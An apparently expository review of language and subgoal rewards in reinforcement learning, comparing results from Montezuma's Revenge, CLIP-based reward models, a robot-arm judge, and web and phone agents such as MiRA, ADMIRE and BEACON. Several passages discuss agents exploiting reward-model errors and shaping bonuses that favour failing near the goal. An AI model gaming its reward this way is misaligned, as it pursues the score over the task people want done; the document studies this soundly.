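Suppose climbing down the ladder scores 0.5 per step and standing at the top scores 0.25, both high enough to earn a reward. An agent that climbs down collects 2.0 in four steps, while one that stands still takes eight steps to collect the same amount. The lower score for the partial match only delays the second agent's reward, after which the pointer moves to the conveyor belt even though the agent is still at the top of the ladder.

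### Weak baselines and partial matches

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, argue that language rewards seemed successful in earlier work because they were compared with agents that explore poorly. In three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, the game used to test LEARN, PPO alone never reached the goal, while PPO with a standard novelty reward reached it in every run. A language reward can therefore improve on PPO alone and still worsen an agent that already explores well.

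Their theoretical argument concerns partial matches. Let G be the average return of policies that reach the goal, and L the average return of policies that match the instruction only in part. The paper writes the direction of a policy update as

c × L × ∇π + (G − L) × P(goal) × ∇π,

where P(goal) is the probability that the current policy reaches the goal, ∇π is the change that makes an action more likely, and c is treated as a constant. Huang and his co-authors interpret the second term as the push towards the goal. If a success returns 1 and a partial match returns 0, the gap G − L is 1. If a partial match returns 0.5, the gap is half as large and the push is weaker. They interpret the first term, which grows with L, as a push in the wrong direction.

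However, both terms multiply the same ∇π, so the formula does not distinguish a right direction from a wrong one. The 2024 paper reprints a proof of the same form, labeled "deprecated" after a reviewer found it problematic, and offers a different analysis. The 2023 paper's case against partial matches therefore depends mostly on its experiments.

A trained reward model can fail for many reasons, including poor data, so Huang and colleagues isolated the effect of partial matches by writing programs that compare the agent's actions and states with target sequences for each sentence. One program gives a reward of 1 for a full match and requires the sentences in order. Another also gives 0.5 for a partial match, still in order. A third gives the same rewards but accepts the sentences in any order. The researchers also trained a classifier on the 5,000 described clips collected for LEARN. They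 ran each version with the novelty reward ten times per room, for 20 million frames. In room A2, they also tested the rewards for full matches without the novelty reward.

The table gives a learning score, which is higher if the agent wins earlier and more often during training. The figure in brackets is the share of runs that ever reached the goal.

| Reward added to PPO | Room A1 | Room A2 | Room B3 |
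|---|---|---|---|
| novelty only | 0.201 (100%) | 0.633 (100%) | 0.817 (100%) |
| novelty + full matches, in order | 0.433 (100%) | 0.571 (100%) | 0.821 (100%) |
| novelty + partial matches, in order | 0.225 (50%) | 0.165 (70%) | 0.161 (100%) |
| novelty + partial matches, any order | 0.152 (50%) | failed (0%) | failed (0%) |
| novelty + trained classifier | 0.174 (40%) | failed (0%) | 0.033 (10%) |

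In room A2, the agent has to climb down a ladder, get past a skull, fetch a key and return to a locked door near its starting point. When the order did not matter, the agent kept pursuing the reward for the last sentence, an instruction to walk to the door, and never fetched the key. A full match earned more in total than a partial one under all the rules, so an agent that knew every option would still have chosen the full match. The false rewards kept the agents from discovering this within 20 million frames. Policy invariance alone would not have prevented that, because it keeps the best policy unchanged but does not ensure that the agent finds it.

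In room A1, which is easier, the false rewards did not significantly lower the learning score, though at most half of those runs reached the goal. Correct language rewards doubled the score in that room. In room A2, even correct rewards slowed the agent slightly. The agent with only the novelty reward had found a shortcut, jumping straight to a rope, while the instructions told the other agents to take the ladder and the conveyor belt. All three rooms are from one game, and Huang and his co-authors accept that the effect may depend on the difficulty of the task.

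### Reversed videos and negated instructions

Models like CLIP are known to treat a sentence somewhat like a bag of words. *FoMo rewards* (Lubana, Brehmer and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a picture of a person wearing a hat, where the model recognises the person and the hat but not that the person is wearing it. For the same reason, these models give "do A then B" and "do B then A" almost the same vector.

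In their 2024 paper, Huang and colleagues tested this with pairs of trajectories and instructions. They first adapted CLIP to three games, using 80,000 pairs each for Crafter and for MiniGrid, a grid world like BabyAI's, and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge. They then took matching pairs and changed them so that the behaviour no longer fulfilled the instruction:

- They played the frames backwards.
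- They added "do not" to the instruction.
- They joined two episodes and their instructions, then swapped the order in only the video or only the text.
- They joined two instructions but showed only the first episode.

The model still gave these pairs high scores, although the researchers had included similar altered pairs as negative examples in its training.

They then used the adapted models to train agents. Pixl2R, a successor to LEARN, scores only the latest frame. ELLM−, a variant of ELLM with fixed instructions written by an expert, scores changes across the agent's recent trajectory. In MiniGrid, the agent had to touch at least three objects in the right order in a nine-room world. In Crafter, the instructions led to mining a diamond. Training lasted one million frames, or eight million for Montezuma's Revenge. The scores below combine the success rates on the individual instructions,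 and higher is better.

| Reward added to PPO | Montezuma | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| novelty (a method called DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM− | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R + novelty | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM− + novelty | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

In MiniGrid and Crafter, adding either language reward to the novelty reward made the agent perform much worse. In Montezuma's Revenge it made almost no difference, and no agent came close to solving the game.

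False positives are one cause. Maps of where the agents received rewards in Montezuma's Revenge include places where they were falling off cliffs. But the other two games don't isolate the effect of false positives. In MiniGrid, the models also missed many real successes, probably because the game's abstract shapes look unlike the photographs and drawings CLIP learned from. In Crafter, the fixed list of instructions was also a handicap, since it had no instruction for what to do when a zombie attacked.

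On Crafter's fixed set of test pairs, about 98% of the matches that the models reported were real, but the training results were still poor. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar situations that a learning agent gets into. The proportion of steps on which the agent fails to fulfil the instruction also matters. If a model wrongly rewards 1% of steps and an untrained agent fulfils the instruction on one step in 1,000, false rewards outnumber true ones by about ten to one, even if the model does well on a test set with many successes.

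### Missed rewards and false rewards compared

The 2024 paper objects to rewards that are too high, not to subgoal rewards in general. It argues that when rewards are very rare, training resembles a random walk, which needs about D² steps to cover a distance D. Correct rewards at the end of five equal stretches reduce the total to about 5 × (D/5)², or D²/5, steps.

The argument treats the language reward as an estimate h(s) of V*(s), the return that the best policy would get from state s. It uses an earlier result about such estimates, which limits the loss from training on them to at most (1 − β)γ(A + B), with

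A = E_best[ Σ (βγ)^(t−1) (V*(s_t) − h(s_t)) ]

B = E_agent[ Σ γ^(t−1) (h(s_t) − Ṽ*(s_t)) ].

Here β is between 0 and 1, with smaller values giving the estimate more weight, and Ṽ* is the best return under the altered reward. A is an average over the states the best policy visits, and B is an average over the states the agent visits.

A missed reward makes h too low and increases A. If h is cautious enough everywhere, B is zero or negative, so A alone bounds the loss. A false reward makes h too high in some state and can increase B. Training then draws the agent towards that state, and perhaps similar ones, which increases B further. This explains how false rewards could do more damage than missed ones, but it does not prove that they always do, because it compares upper bounds on the loss rather than the losses themselves.

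Huang and colleagues also compared missing rewards with false ones directly, using simulated reward models. One version left out x% of the rewards for reaching subgoals. The other gave all of them and added a single reward of 0.1 at each place in x% of the map. The false rewards lowered the agents' final scores more. But x% of the subgoals is far fewer than x% of the places on the map. With five subgoals and 200 places, for example, 20% means one missing reward but 40 false ones.

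The three rooms in the 2023 paper also allow a comparison between missing language rewards and rewards for partial matches, which the 2024 paper makes too. An agent with only a novelty reward is like one whose language rewards are all missing. Its learning score averaged 0.550 across the rooms, compared with 0.608 with correct language rewards and 0.183 with rewards for partial matches. Missing every language reward therefore lowered the average score by 0.058, while rewarding partial matches lowered it by 0.425.

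Missed rewards did little harm here because the novelty reward still led the agent to the goal. In room A2, PPO without a novelty reward always failed, but it succeeded in every run once it had correct language rewards. An agent with no other way to explore would therefore fail if it received none of them. The evidence supports a strict reward model most clearly when the agent has another way to explore.

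### A stricter reward, paid once

The remedy in the 2024 paper is called BiMI. It replaces the continuous score with a single payment for each sentence, after which the pointer moves on. Let S be the model's score for the current sentence and q a threshold. Let F be the share of steps on which the model accepted that sentence during the previous round of training. The reward is

r = max(1[S ≥ q] − F, 0),

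where 1[S ≥ q] is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. If the model accepted "climb down the middle ladder" on 2% of steps, the agent earns 0.98 for it. If the model accepted it on 60% of steps, including many on which the agent was doing something else, the agent earns only 0.40.

Huang and colleagues set q using examples of real matches, aiming to accept at least 90% of them. This limits how many successes the model misses, but the number of failures it accepts still depends on how well its scores separate successes from failures.

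In MiniGrid, giving the reward only once raised Pixl2R's score from 12.4 to 31.2, and also subtracting F raised it to 37.5. In Crafter, subtracting F lowered the score from 10.7 to 7.95. An agent in Crafter has to eat and drink repeatedly to stay alive, so subtracting F reduces the reward for behaviour the agent needs to repeat.

The more important comparison is with the novelty reward alone, and adding BiMI to it clearly helped in only one of the three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the two models scored 0.267 and 0.279 with BiMI, well above the 0.174 for novelty alone. In MiniGrid they scored 57.7 and 56.2 against 55.5, which is little or no gain, although BiMI removed most of the harm there. In Crafter they scored 11.0 and 13.1, well below the 19.7 for novelty alone.

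### Agents trained on the model's reward alone

Baumli and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion. They rewarded their agents only with the 0 or 1 computed from CLIP, without any task or novelty reward, and used the simulator's true reward purely for evaluation. They did not adapt CLIP to the test worlds.

In Playhouse, a simulated home seen in first person, the agent had to find an object, lift it, or place it near another. In AndroidEnv, an emulated phone, it had to open one of ten common apps, or one of about sixty in a harder version. As the agents learned to earn more of the model's reward, their true reward on goals held out from training also rose. A gap between the two remained because the model makes mistakes. Baumli and colleagues observed no reward hacking within their training budget.

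They also compared models of different sizes, from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The larger ones judged recorded Playhouse episodes more accurately, and agents trained on their rewards did better at the real tasks. Wording the goal as "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", probably because CLIP learned from captions that describe what a picture shows.

Several differences between the set-ups help explain the disagreement. In Baumli and colleagues' experiments, the episode ends as soon as the model gives a reward, so an agent can earn at most 1 and cannot collect repeated partial rewards by standing at the top of a ladder. A false positive can still mislead the agent, because it gets the highest discounted return by reaching a rewarded state as quickly as possible, whether or not the task is done.

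The goals are also easier to judge, because a single image usually shows whether an app is open or the agent is holding an object, regardless of what happened earlier. In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, the agents had to follow instructions in order, and a position that is progress before the agent has the key can be a dead end afterwards. Household scenes and phone screens are probably also closer to CLIP's training images than a grid of coloured shapes is.

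Finally, the two groups tested different things. Baumli and colleagues tested whether the true reward rises when an agent maximises the model's reward, while Huang and colleagues tested whether a language reward helps an agent that already has a good novelty reward. A reward can pass the first test and fail the second, and Baumli and colleagues did not compare theirs with a novelty reward.

### Progress and success in robot learning

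A robot needs to know how far it has got as well as whether it has finished. Fu and colleagues turn CLIP's similarity into a measure of progress by adding two small networks to it and training them during reinforcement learning. If one image should rank above another, the loss is

max(0, r(worse) − r(better) + δ),

where r is the adjusted similarity and δ is a margin. Images from successful episodes should rank above images from failures, and later images in a successful episode above earlier ones. With a margin of 0.1, an early image at 0.30 and a later one at 0.25 give a loss of 0.15, and training moves the later image up.

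This method needs successful episodes, and an agent stuck beside the door handle produces none. Fu and colleagues therefore have it alternate control with a second agent, trained only on the task reward, until some episodes succeed. Before that, they rank images by their distance from a picture of the finished task.

Lubana and colleagues estimate progress with a language model that receives the video so far and computes how probable the instruction is as a description of it. The reward is the sum of the log-probabilities of the instruction's words:

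log P(instruction | video) = Σ log P(word n | video, words before n).

This gives a reward at every step, whereas a yes-or-no judgement may stay at "no" for most of the task. The correct behaviour scored higher than several similar but wrong ones, such as picking up the wrong object. But Lubana and colleagues trained no agents on this reward, so it had not yet been tested under optimisation. The 2026 results of RM-VLM also showed that order is still a problem for progress estimates.

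Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, use a vision-language model to judge whole attempts by a real robot arm. The arm performs five kinds of task, among them stacking blocks, scooping snacks into a bowl and drawing a circle. In each of two rounds, the system goes through these steps:

1. The robot attempts each kind of task 50 times, and the researchers label each attempt as a success or a failure.
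2. A world model, which predicts what the cameras would show after a given action, learns from these attempts.
3. The robot's policy acts inside the world model, producing 500 imagined attempts per task.
4. A vision-language model with four billion parameters, fine-tuned on the labelled attempts, watches 16 frames of each imagined attempt and judges whether the robot carried out the instruction.
5. The policy learns to imitate the real successes and the imagined attempts that the judge accepts.

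When the judge answered only yes or no, it accepted too many failed attempts, a fault that judges of text share. Guo and colleagues checked it against their own labels for 40 attempts. It accepted 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures, so about a third of the attempts it accepted were failures. They therefore accept an attempt only if the judge gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. They report that this substantially reduced the number of false positives and made the judge more conservative. Because the check included only 18 failures, the true rate at which plain yes-or-no answers accept failures could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

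The problem is worse on hard tasks. Before this training, the robot drew a complete circle in 22% of attempts. If it did equally well in the world model, 500 imagined attempts would contain 110 successes and 390 failures. At the error rates from the check, a judge giving plain answers would accept about 75 of the successes and 173 of the failures, so the robot would mostly imitate failures. Missed successes matter less here because the system can easily imagine more attempts.

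The world model can also produce false positives by showing a success where the real robot would have failed. Even a perfect judge of video would accept these. Guo and colleagues took 50 short clips, 20 of which ended in failure, and replayed their recorded actions in the world model. After training on expert demonstrations alone, the world model showed 11 of the 20 failures as successes. After also training on the robot's own attempts, including failed ones, it showed only one of the failures as a success, but it showed four of the 30 real successes as failures, up from two.

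After two rounds, the robot's average success rate had risen from 46.0% to 86.8%, compared with 75.2% for a robot that imitated only its real successes. The researchers measured these rates on the physical robot, so the gain is not just a higher score from the judge. The judge also has less influence than in the earlier systems, because it filters training examples in two rounds, while the agents in Montezuma's Revenge had millions of steps to find behavior that the reward model rewarded too highly. The experiments varied the amount of imagined data but not the threshold, so they do not show how much of the gain came from the 0.8 threshold.

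## Milestones for web agents: MiRA

MiRA, a training method that Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026, rewards web agents for progress during a task as well as for completing it. A language model supplies the subgoals, as in ELLM. MiRA trains another network, the potential critic, to turn completed subgoals into a continuous estimate of progress, and the agent receives the change in that estimate as a reward.

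The researchers first used a language model to sort the failures of existing agents, and it agreed with human labels on 37 of 40 test examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, got stuck in 48% of its runs, repeating one action or a short cycle of actions. Agents that get stuck have often done part of the task already, so rewarding partial progress looked promising.

### From a task to four subgoals

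Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the subgoals from the instruction and a screenshot of the starting page. The prompt demands a fixed number of them, four in the published examples, and includes two worked examples for each type of website. For the instruction to create a public project called "awesome-llms" with three named members, the subgoals were, in short:

1. Open the page for creating a project.
2. Enter the name and make the project public.
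3. Finish creating the project.
4. Add the three people on the members page.

The same model, with a different prompt, serves as the completion detector. It goes through a recorded run and marks at every step which subgoals the agent has completed.

### From subgoals to a reward

A plain count of completed subgoals would stay flat for several steps and then jump. MiRA therefore fills in the steps between completions. Let K be the number of subgoals and t_j the step at which the agent completes its j-th one, with t₀ = 0. For a step t between t_j and t_{j+1}, the progress label is

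p_t = (j + w) / K, where w = (t − t_j) / (t_{j+1} − t_j).

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a successful run of nine steps and three subgoals, which the agent completes at steps 2, 4 and 6. The last three steps are finishing touches such as scrolling, checking the result and exiting. The labels are:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
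| Progress | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1 |

MiRA stretches the last interval to the end of the run, so progress reaches 1 at step 9, even though the agent has completed all three subgoals by step 6. At step 7, the weight w is (7 − 4)/(9 − 4) = 0.6 and the label is (2 + 0.6)/3 ≈ 0.87. Without this stretching, the agent would earn nothing for the last steps, which it needs to finish the task.

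The potential critic is a language model with a small added network that outputs a number between 0 and 1. It takes the instruction, the actions so far and the current page as input, and learns to predict the progress labels. Its first training data came from two earlier agents working on 1,237 tasks. Wang and colleagues kept only successful runs of fewer than 15 steps and threw out any in which the agent repeated an action more than five times. The critic keeps learning from new successful runs while the agent trains.

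With P for the critic's estimate, the reward for moving from state s to s' becomes

r' = r + α[P(s') − P(s)].

The researchers set α to 0.3. If the critic reproduced the labels in the table exactly, the agent would earn 0.05 for each of the first four steps and 0.02 for each of the last five, for a total of 0.3 on top of a task reward of 1.

A separate value critic V learns only from final outcomes and estimates the probability that the run will succeed. To judge an action, MiRA mixes two quantities:

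one step: r' + γV(s') − V(s)

whole run: G − V(s),

where G is the discounted sum of the rewards r' from that action to the end of the run. If the mixture is positive, training makes the action more likely, within limits on how far the policy may move from an earlier version. This happens over six rounds. In each round the agent attempts a set of tasks and learns from the recordings, and the next set favours tasks similar to the ones it failed.

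### How well the subgoals predicted success

Wang and colleagues tested the subgoals on runs of an agent they had already trained with MiRA. They compared the subgoals the detector marked complete with the true final outcome.

First, the researchers used completion of every subgoal to predict success. The precision was 0.79, so 79% of the runs that completed every subgoal succeeded. The recall was 0.60, so only 60% of the successful runs had completed every subgoal. The smallest counts that fit both figures are 38 runs that completed every subgoal and succeeded, 10 that completed every subgoal but failed, and 25 that succeeded with at least one subgoal incomplete. The researchers attributed the incomplete subgoals in successful runs to valid alternative routes, though missed detections would look the same.

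The share of subgoals completed did better as a graded score, with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.84. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, counting ties as half. A useless score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1.

Kendall's τ measures the same tendency over all pairs of runs. It is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. For completed subgoals and success, τ was 0.46. This is compatible with the higher AUROC because the two measures use different scales and τ includes pairs that the AUROC leaves out, such as two successes with different numbers of completed subgoals.

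These results probably make the subgoals look somewhat better than they are. The researchers revised the prompts and repeated the test until they found the best version, and a version chosen this way tends to do worse on new tasks. The last subgoal can also nearly restate the task. If the task is to report an invoice's total, for example, the last subgoal is to identify that total. However, the runs came from an agent that had trained on the subgoal reward, so the link between subgoals and success remained after some optimisation.

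### Results on WebArena-Lite

WebArena-Lite is a set of 165 tasks on working copies of five kinds of website. All the agents in this table use Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. The supervised agent learned by imitating recorded solutions, and the other three started from that agent and trained further with reinforcement learning. DigiRL and WebRL are earlier methods without subgoal rewards. The figures are success rates in percent.

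| Training | Reddit | GitLab | Shop administration | Map | Shopping | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 52.6 | 40.0 | 42.9 | 23.1 | 17.8 | 30.9 |
| DigiRL | 52.6 | 46.7 | 37.1 | 34.6 | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| WebRL | 68.4 | 43.3 | 40.0 | 30.8 | 20.0 | 35.1 |
| MiRA | 73.7 | 56.7 | 54.3 | 30.8 | 28.9 | 43.0 |

Wang and colleagues also report that MiRA raised Gemma from 6.4% to 43.0%, above GPT-4o's 13.9%. Neither comparison isolates the effect of subgoal rewards, because supervised training produced most of Gemma's gain (from 6.4% to 30.9%) and GPT-4o had no training on these websites. MiRA's 7.9-point lead over WebRL on the same model is more informative.

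MiRA's lead is uncertain because there are only 165 tasks. A success rate of 43% has a standard error of about 3.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 51%. If the agents' results were independent, the 95% interval for MiRA's lead would be about −3 to 18 points over WebRL and about 2 to 22 points over the supervised agent.

Both agents attempted the same tasks, however, so a paired test would be more sensitive. MiRA solved 71 tasks and WebRL about 58. This difference would be significant at the 5% level if fewer than about 44 tasks were solved by only one of the agents, but that number cannot be worked out from the published totals. Averaged over five training runs, MiRA rose to 43%, while the same method without subgoals levelled off near 35%. A lucky training run is therefore an unlikely explanation for MiRA's advantage, although repeated training cannot correct for an unrepresentative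 set of tasks.

WebRL did better with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 than with Gemma. Its success rate with Llama was 38.8% according to the results table and 38.4% according to the abstract. WebRL's developers released the Llama agent, whereas Wang and colleagues trained the Gemma version themselves. MiRA leads the Llama agent by only about four points, though the underlying models differ.

The task counts are also inconsistent. The paper lists 35, 26, 45, 19 and 30 tasks for the five websites, which add up to 155. MiRA's rates on the individual sites correspond to 71 successes, but the published overall rate of 43.0% is 71 divided by 165. Either ten tasks are missing from the breakdown and MiRA solved none of them, or the overall rate has the wrong denominator and should be 45.8%. The overall rates for the supervised method and DigiRL also match a denominator of 165, so the comparison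 between methods hardly changes either way.

### What each part contributed

Wang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of MiRA and trained each version three times. Without the potential critic, the success rate levelled off near 35%, about eight points below the full method. With a more common rule for updating the policy, it reached only about 33%. When actions were judged by the one-step quantity alone, it fell to about 25% early in training and then recovered to just over 37%. The subgoal reward therefore accounts for a good part of the gain, but its effect depends on the rest of the training method.

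The types of failure also changed. The supervised agent got stuck in about 33% of runs, WebRL in about 25% and MiRA in about 21%. But MiRA stopped at the wrong page or with the wrong answer more often, in about 31% of runs. Wang and colleagues saw this in all the trained agents. They explain that training rewards successful endings, so agents learn to stop even when they are unsure. The judge model that supplies the task reward adds to the problem because it often accepts a run for reaching the right page, without checking the answer.

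During training, the agent completed more of its subgoals as its success rate rose. In the first round, it mostly stalled on the first two subgoals. By the sixth round, it was working through them in order.

### Subgoals at run time

Subgoals can also help an agent without any reward or training. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro review its run before each action, work out which subgoals it had completed, and plan the next step. The success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%. When they limited the model to 256 tokens of reasoning per step, the rate was only 24.3%, so much of the gain may depend on longer reasoning. MiRA's 43.0% success rate does not include this kind of planning.

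Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, use subgoals to choose between actions. They trained a model to write a checklist for an instruction and then judge each item as done, in progress or not done. For a checklist of L items, the score of a proposed action is

(1/L) Σ [P(done) + 0.5 × P(in progress)].

Suppose there are four items. The model gives the first a probability of 0.9 of being done and 0.1 of being in progress. It gives the second 0.2 and 0.6, and the other two zero for both. The score is (0.95 + 0.5)/4 ≈ 0.36.

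At each step, the agent proposes five actions and takes the one with the highest score. On WebArena-Lite, this raised the success rate of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, from 23.6% to 34.5%, or from 39 tasks to 57. The checklist matters a lot when the judge has no special training. With GPT-4o-mini as its own judge, the success rate was 24.2% with a checklist and 15.8% without one, well below the 23.6% it achieved with no judge. A weak judge can also lower a stronger agent's success rate. On its own, GPT-4o succeeded on 31.5% of tasks, compared with 26.7% when GPT-4o-mini chose among its actions with a checklist.

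Kim and colleagues plotted scores for 30 successful and 30 failed runs. The scores rose steadily in the successful runs and stayed fairly flat in the failed ones, which agrees with MiRA's finding that partial progress predicts success. The checklists sometimes contained invented steps, such as using a filter that the website did not have. An agent in training could never earn the reward for such a step and might waste time attempting it.

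Web-Shepherd has not yet been tested that way, because Kim and colleagues left its use in reinforcement learning to future work. Choosing among five actions exploits a score's errors much less than training does, since a trained agent can learn to produce whatever actions the judge overrates.

### Does MiRA's reward bias the agent?

Wang and colleagues argue that the potential critic "does not bias the optimal policy away from true task completion" because the value critic learns from final success alone and the potential critic learns only from successful runs. Elsewhere they contradict this conclusion, correctly saying that their method does not meet the strict conditions for policy invariance.

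Leave discounting aside for a moment. Over a run that ends in state s_T, the added rewards sum to

α[P(s_T) − P(s₀)].

The intermediate estimates cancel, so loops add no reward. But MiRA does not set the final potential to zero, the remedy Grześ proposed, so a failed run that starts at an estimate of 0 and ends at 0.8 keeps a bonus of 0.24.

As in the ELLA example with the two yellow keys, training can therefore favour a policy that completes the task less often but fails closer to the goal. The risk is greater here because even good web agents fail often. In the worst case, training could favour a policy that succeeds only 26% of the time over one that succeeds 43% of the time. That would require all of the better policy's failures to end at 0 and all of the other policy's failures to end at 1, so the actual drop in success rate should be much smaller.

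Discounting makes the problem somewhat worse. The standard shaping formula multiplies the new potential by γ, but MiRA leaves this factor out even though it discounts at γ = 0.9. The intermediate estimates no longer cancel exactly, and the agent gains by making progress early. Discounted to the start of the run, completing three of four subgoals in the first three actions is worth about 0.20, while the task reward for finishing on the fifteenth action is only about 0.23.

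The separate value critic also fails to remove the bias. If a critic learned to predict the shaped rewards, under the standard formula its estimate would settle at V(s) − αP(s), and the potentials would cancel when MiRA judged an action by the one-step quantity. MiRA's value critic predicts only success, so the term α[P(s') − P(s)] remains. For example, suppose an action completes one of four subgoals but lowers the probability of success from 0.50 to 0.45. Ignoring discounting, the one-step quantity is

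−0.05 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.025.

This is positive, so the one-step part of the training signal makes the harmful action more likely.

Training the potential critic only on successful runs keeps the aimless steps of failed runs out of the labels, but it also gives the critic no examples of failure. If agents open a certain menu in nearly every run, successful or not, the critic may learn to treat opening it as progress. Wang and colleagues expect subgoals unrelated to success to lose their influence because the critic will predict them poorly, but a critic trained without failures cannot learn which subgoals distinguish success from failure.

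The tests of α suggest that the bias matters in practice when the extra reward is large:

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 28.5% | 25.5% |

At 0.8, the agent did worse than with no subgoal reward. Wang and colleagues say it overfitted to subgoal progress at the expense of the task, which is in tension with their claim that the reward does not bias it. We can't tell from the table whether the reward biases the agent, because even a policy-invariant reward can slow learning if badly scaled, and the gap between 30.9% and 25.5% is within sampling error.

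The researchers chose 0.3 on what they describe as held-out validation tasks, but all five rates correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 165, the size of the final test. If the researchers chose it on the test tasks, the 43.0% is slightly too favourable.

### Deliberate credit for failed runs

A bonus can still be useful even if failed runs keep it. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) deliberately give such bonuses when training agents to operate phones. Their system, ADMIRE, uses a language model to extract a list of milestones from a successful run and revise it when the agent finds a better route. A second model compares the description of each action with the next milestone and accepts a match if the two are similar enough. It doesn't check the action's effect, so a click on "Search" may count even if nothing loads.

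In a successful run, ADMIRE gives extra reward only to actions that reach a milestone. In a failed run, it gives every action a base reward of k/K, where k is the number of milestones reached and K is the number on the list, and it gives more to actions that reach a milestone. If the agent reaches four of five milestones and then fails, even its final mistake gets a base reward of 0.8, before the scaling that ADMIRE applies to all milestone rewards.

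On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 32.8% of tasks before reinforcement learning, 39.7% after training on the task reward, and 44.0% with ADMIRE. Of the changes Zheng, Mo and colleagues tried, removing the base reward from failed runs lowered the results most, and adding it to successful runs also lowered them. As with ELLA, the extra reward seems most useful in failed runs.

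The evidence on the hardest tasks is thin. Success rates were 14.3% before training, 9.5% with the task reward and 19.0% with ADMIRE, which is consistent with three, two and four successes on 21 tasks.

ADMIRE shrinks the milestone reward during training, so the task reward counts for more towards the end. This should limit any lasting bias, but agents did about as well without the reduction.

### Comparing runs that reach the same milestone

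*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces BEACON, a system that uses milestones differently. It builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which runs the agent several times on the same task and compares each run's reward with the group's average. GRPO gives every action in a run the same score, so it penalises a good early action if the agent later fails. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, at least 39% of training runs with GRPO reached some milestone but failed the task, and GRPO treated them like runs that had reached none.

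BEACON detects milestones with hand-written rules. In ALFWorld, the rules check for reports that the agent has picked up or heated an object. In WebShop, a simulated online store, they check for moves to a page closer to the right product. ScienceWorld, a collection of virtual experiments, reports its own subgoals. Such rules should make fewer mistakes than a language model that judges web pages, but someone has to write them for each environment.

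BEACON cuts each run into segments that end at milestones. If a segment ends at step t_k, the action at step t receives a reward of R × 0.95^(t_k − t), where R is a fixed milestone reward, so actions closer to the milestone receive more. Actions after the last milestone receive nothing. BEACON then subtracts the segment's average reward per step across all runs that reached that milestone, and adds the difference to the ordinary GRPO score.

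Suppose two runs reach a milestone, one on its third step and the other on its sixth, and R is 1. Their average rewards per step are 0.951 and 0.883, and the mean of these two averages is 0.917. The action that reaches the milestone scores 1 − 0.917 = 0.083 in both runs. The first action scores −0.014 in the quick run and −0.143 in the slow one, so training favours the shorter route, regardless of what happens after the milestone.

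Under this formula, the added scores balance out over the runs that reached the milestone. BEACON therefore moves credit between actions and, unlike MiRA and ADMIRE, does not give failed runs a lasting bonus.

The table shows success rates for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. GiGPO is an earlier variant of GRPO that compares actions taken in the same state.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
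|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 21.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.1% | 65.0% | 25.8% |
| BEACON | 91.4% | 75.6% | 45.3% |

Wang, Yan and colleagues emphasise the long ALFWorld tasks, where BEACON's success rate was 92.9% and GRPO's was 53.5%. These rates are identical to those for one task type, finding and placing two objects. The test had 128 episodes across six task types, so 92.9% probably means 13 successes in 14 episodes or 26 in 28.

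Each figure comes from one training run, but one of the paper's variants suggests how much results vary by chance. Replacing the factor of 0.95 with 1 makes all the actions in a segment earn the same reward, so the added scores become zero and the formula reduces to GRPO. This variant reached 71.8% on ALFWorld, about the same as GRPO, and 64.1% on WebShop, seven points more than GRPO. Unless the code differs from the published formula, a gap of seven points can therefore arise by chance. BEACON's lead over GiGPO on ALFWorld is smaller than seven points, but its leads over GRPO are far larger.

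The choice of milestones mattered. The ALFWorld success rate was 74.2%, barely above GRPO, when the researchers cut the runs at random places, and 82.8% when they dropped half of the true milestones.

They also removed the comparison of whole runs, so the agent learned only from its scores within segments. On WebShop the success rate fell from 75.6% to 67.9%, still better than GRPO. On ALFWorld it fell from 91.4% to 23.4%. Wang, Yan and colleagues explain that an ALFWorld agent can reach a milestone through actions that later make it fail, and that without the task reward nothing corrects those actions. In WebShop, reaching the next milestone usually brings the agent closer to the right purchase.

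## Sub-questions for agents that search for answers

A search agent is a language model that can query a search engine and read the results before it answers. Its language goal is a question, and its subgoals are smaller questions whose answers lead to the final answer. The systems below differ mainly in how much information they need in advance about the correct intermediate answers. GlobalRAG has a reference answer for every sub-question, while SubSearch has none.

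### One question in two steps

Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *GlobalRAG*, give the example of a question that asks for the first African American mayor of the largest US city by population. Their agent handles it as follows:

1. It writes a plan with two sub-questions, "What is the most populous city in the United States?" and "Who was the first African American mayor of #1?", where #1 stands for the first answer.
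2. It searches for the most populous city and records New York City as #1.
3. It searches for the first African American mayor of New York City and finds David Dinkins.
4. It gives David Dinkins as its final answer.

Search-R1, an earlier agent trained on final answers alone, used the whole question as its search query. The results covered mayors of Compton, Springfield and Cincinnati, and the agent answered with the Cincinnati mayor.

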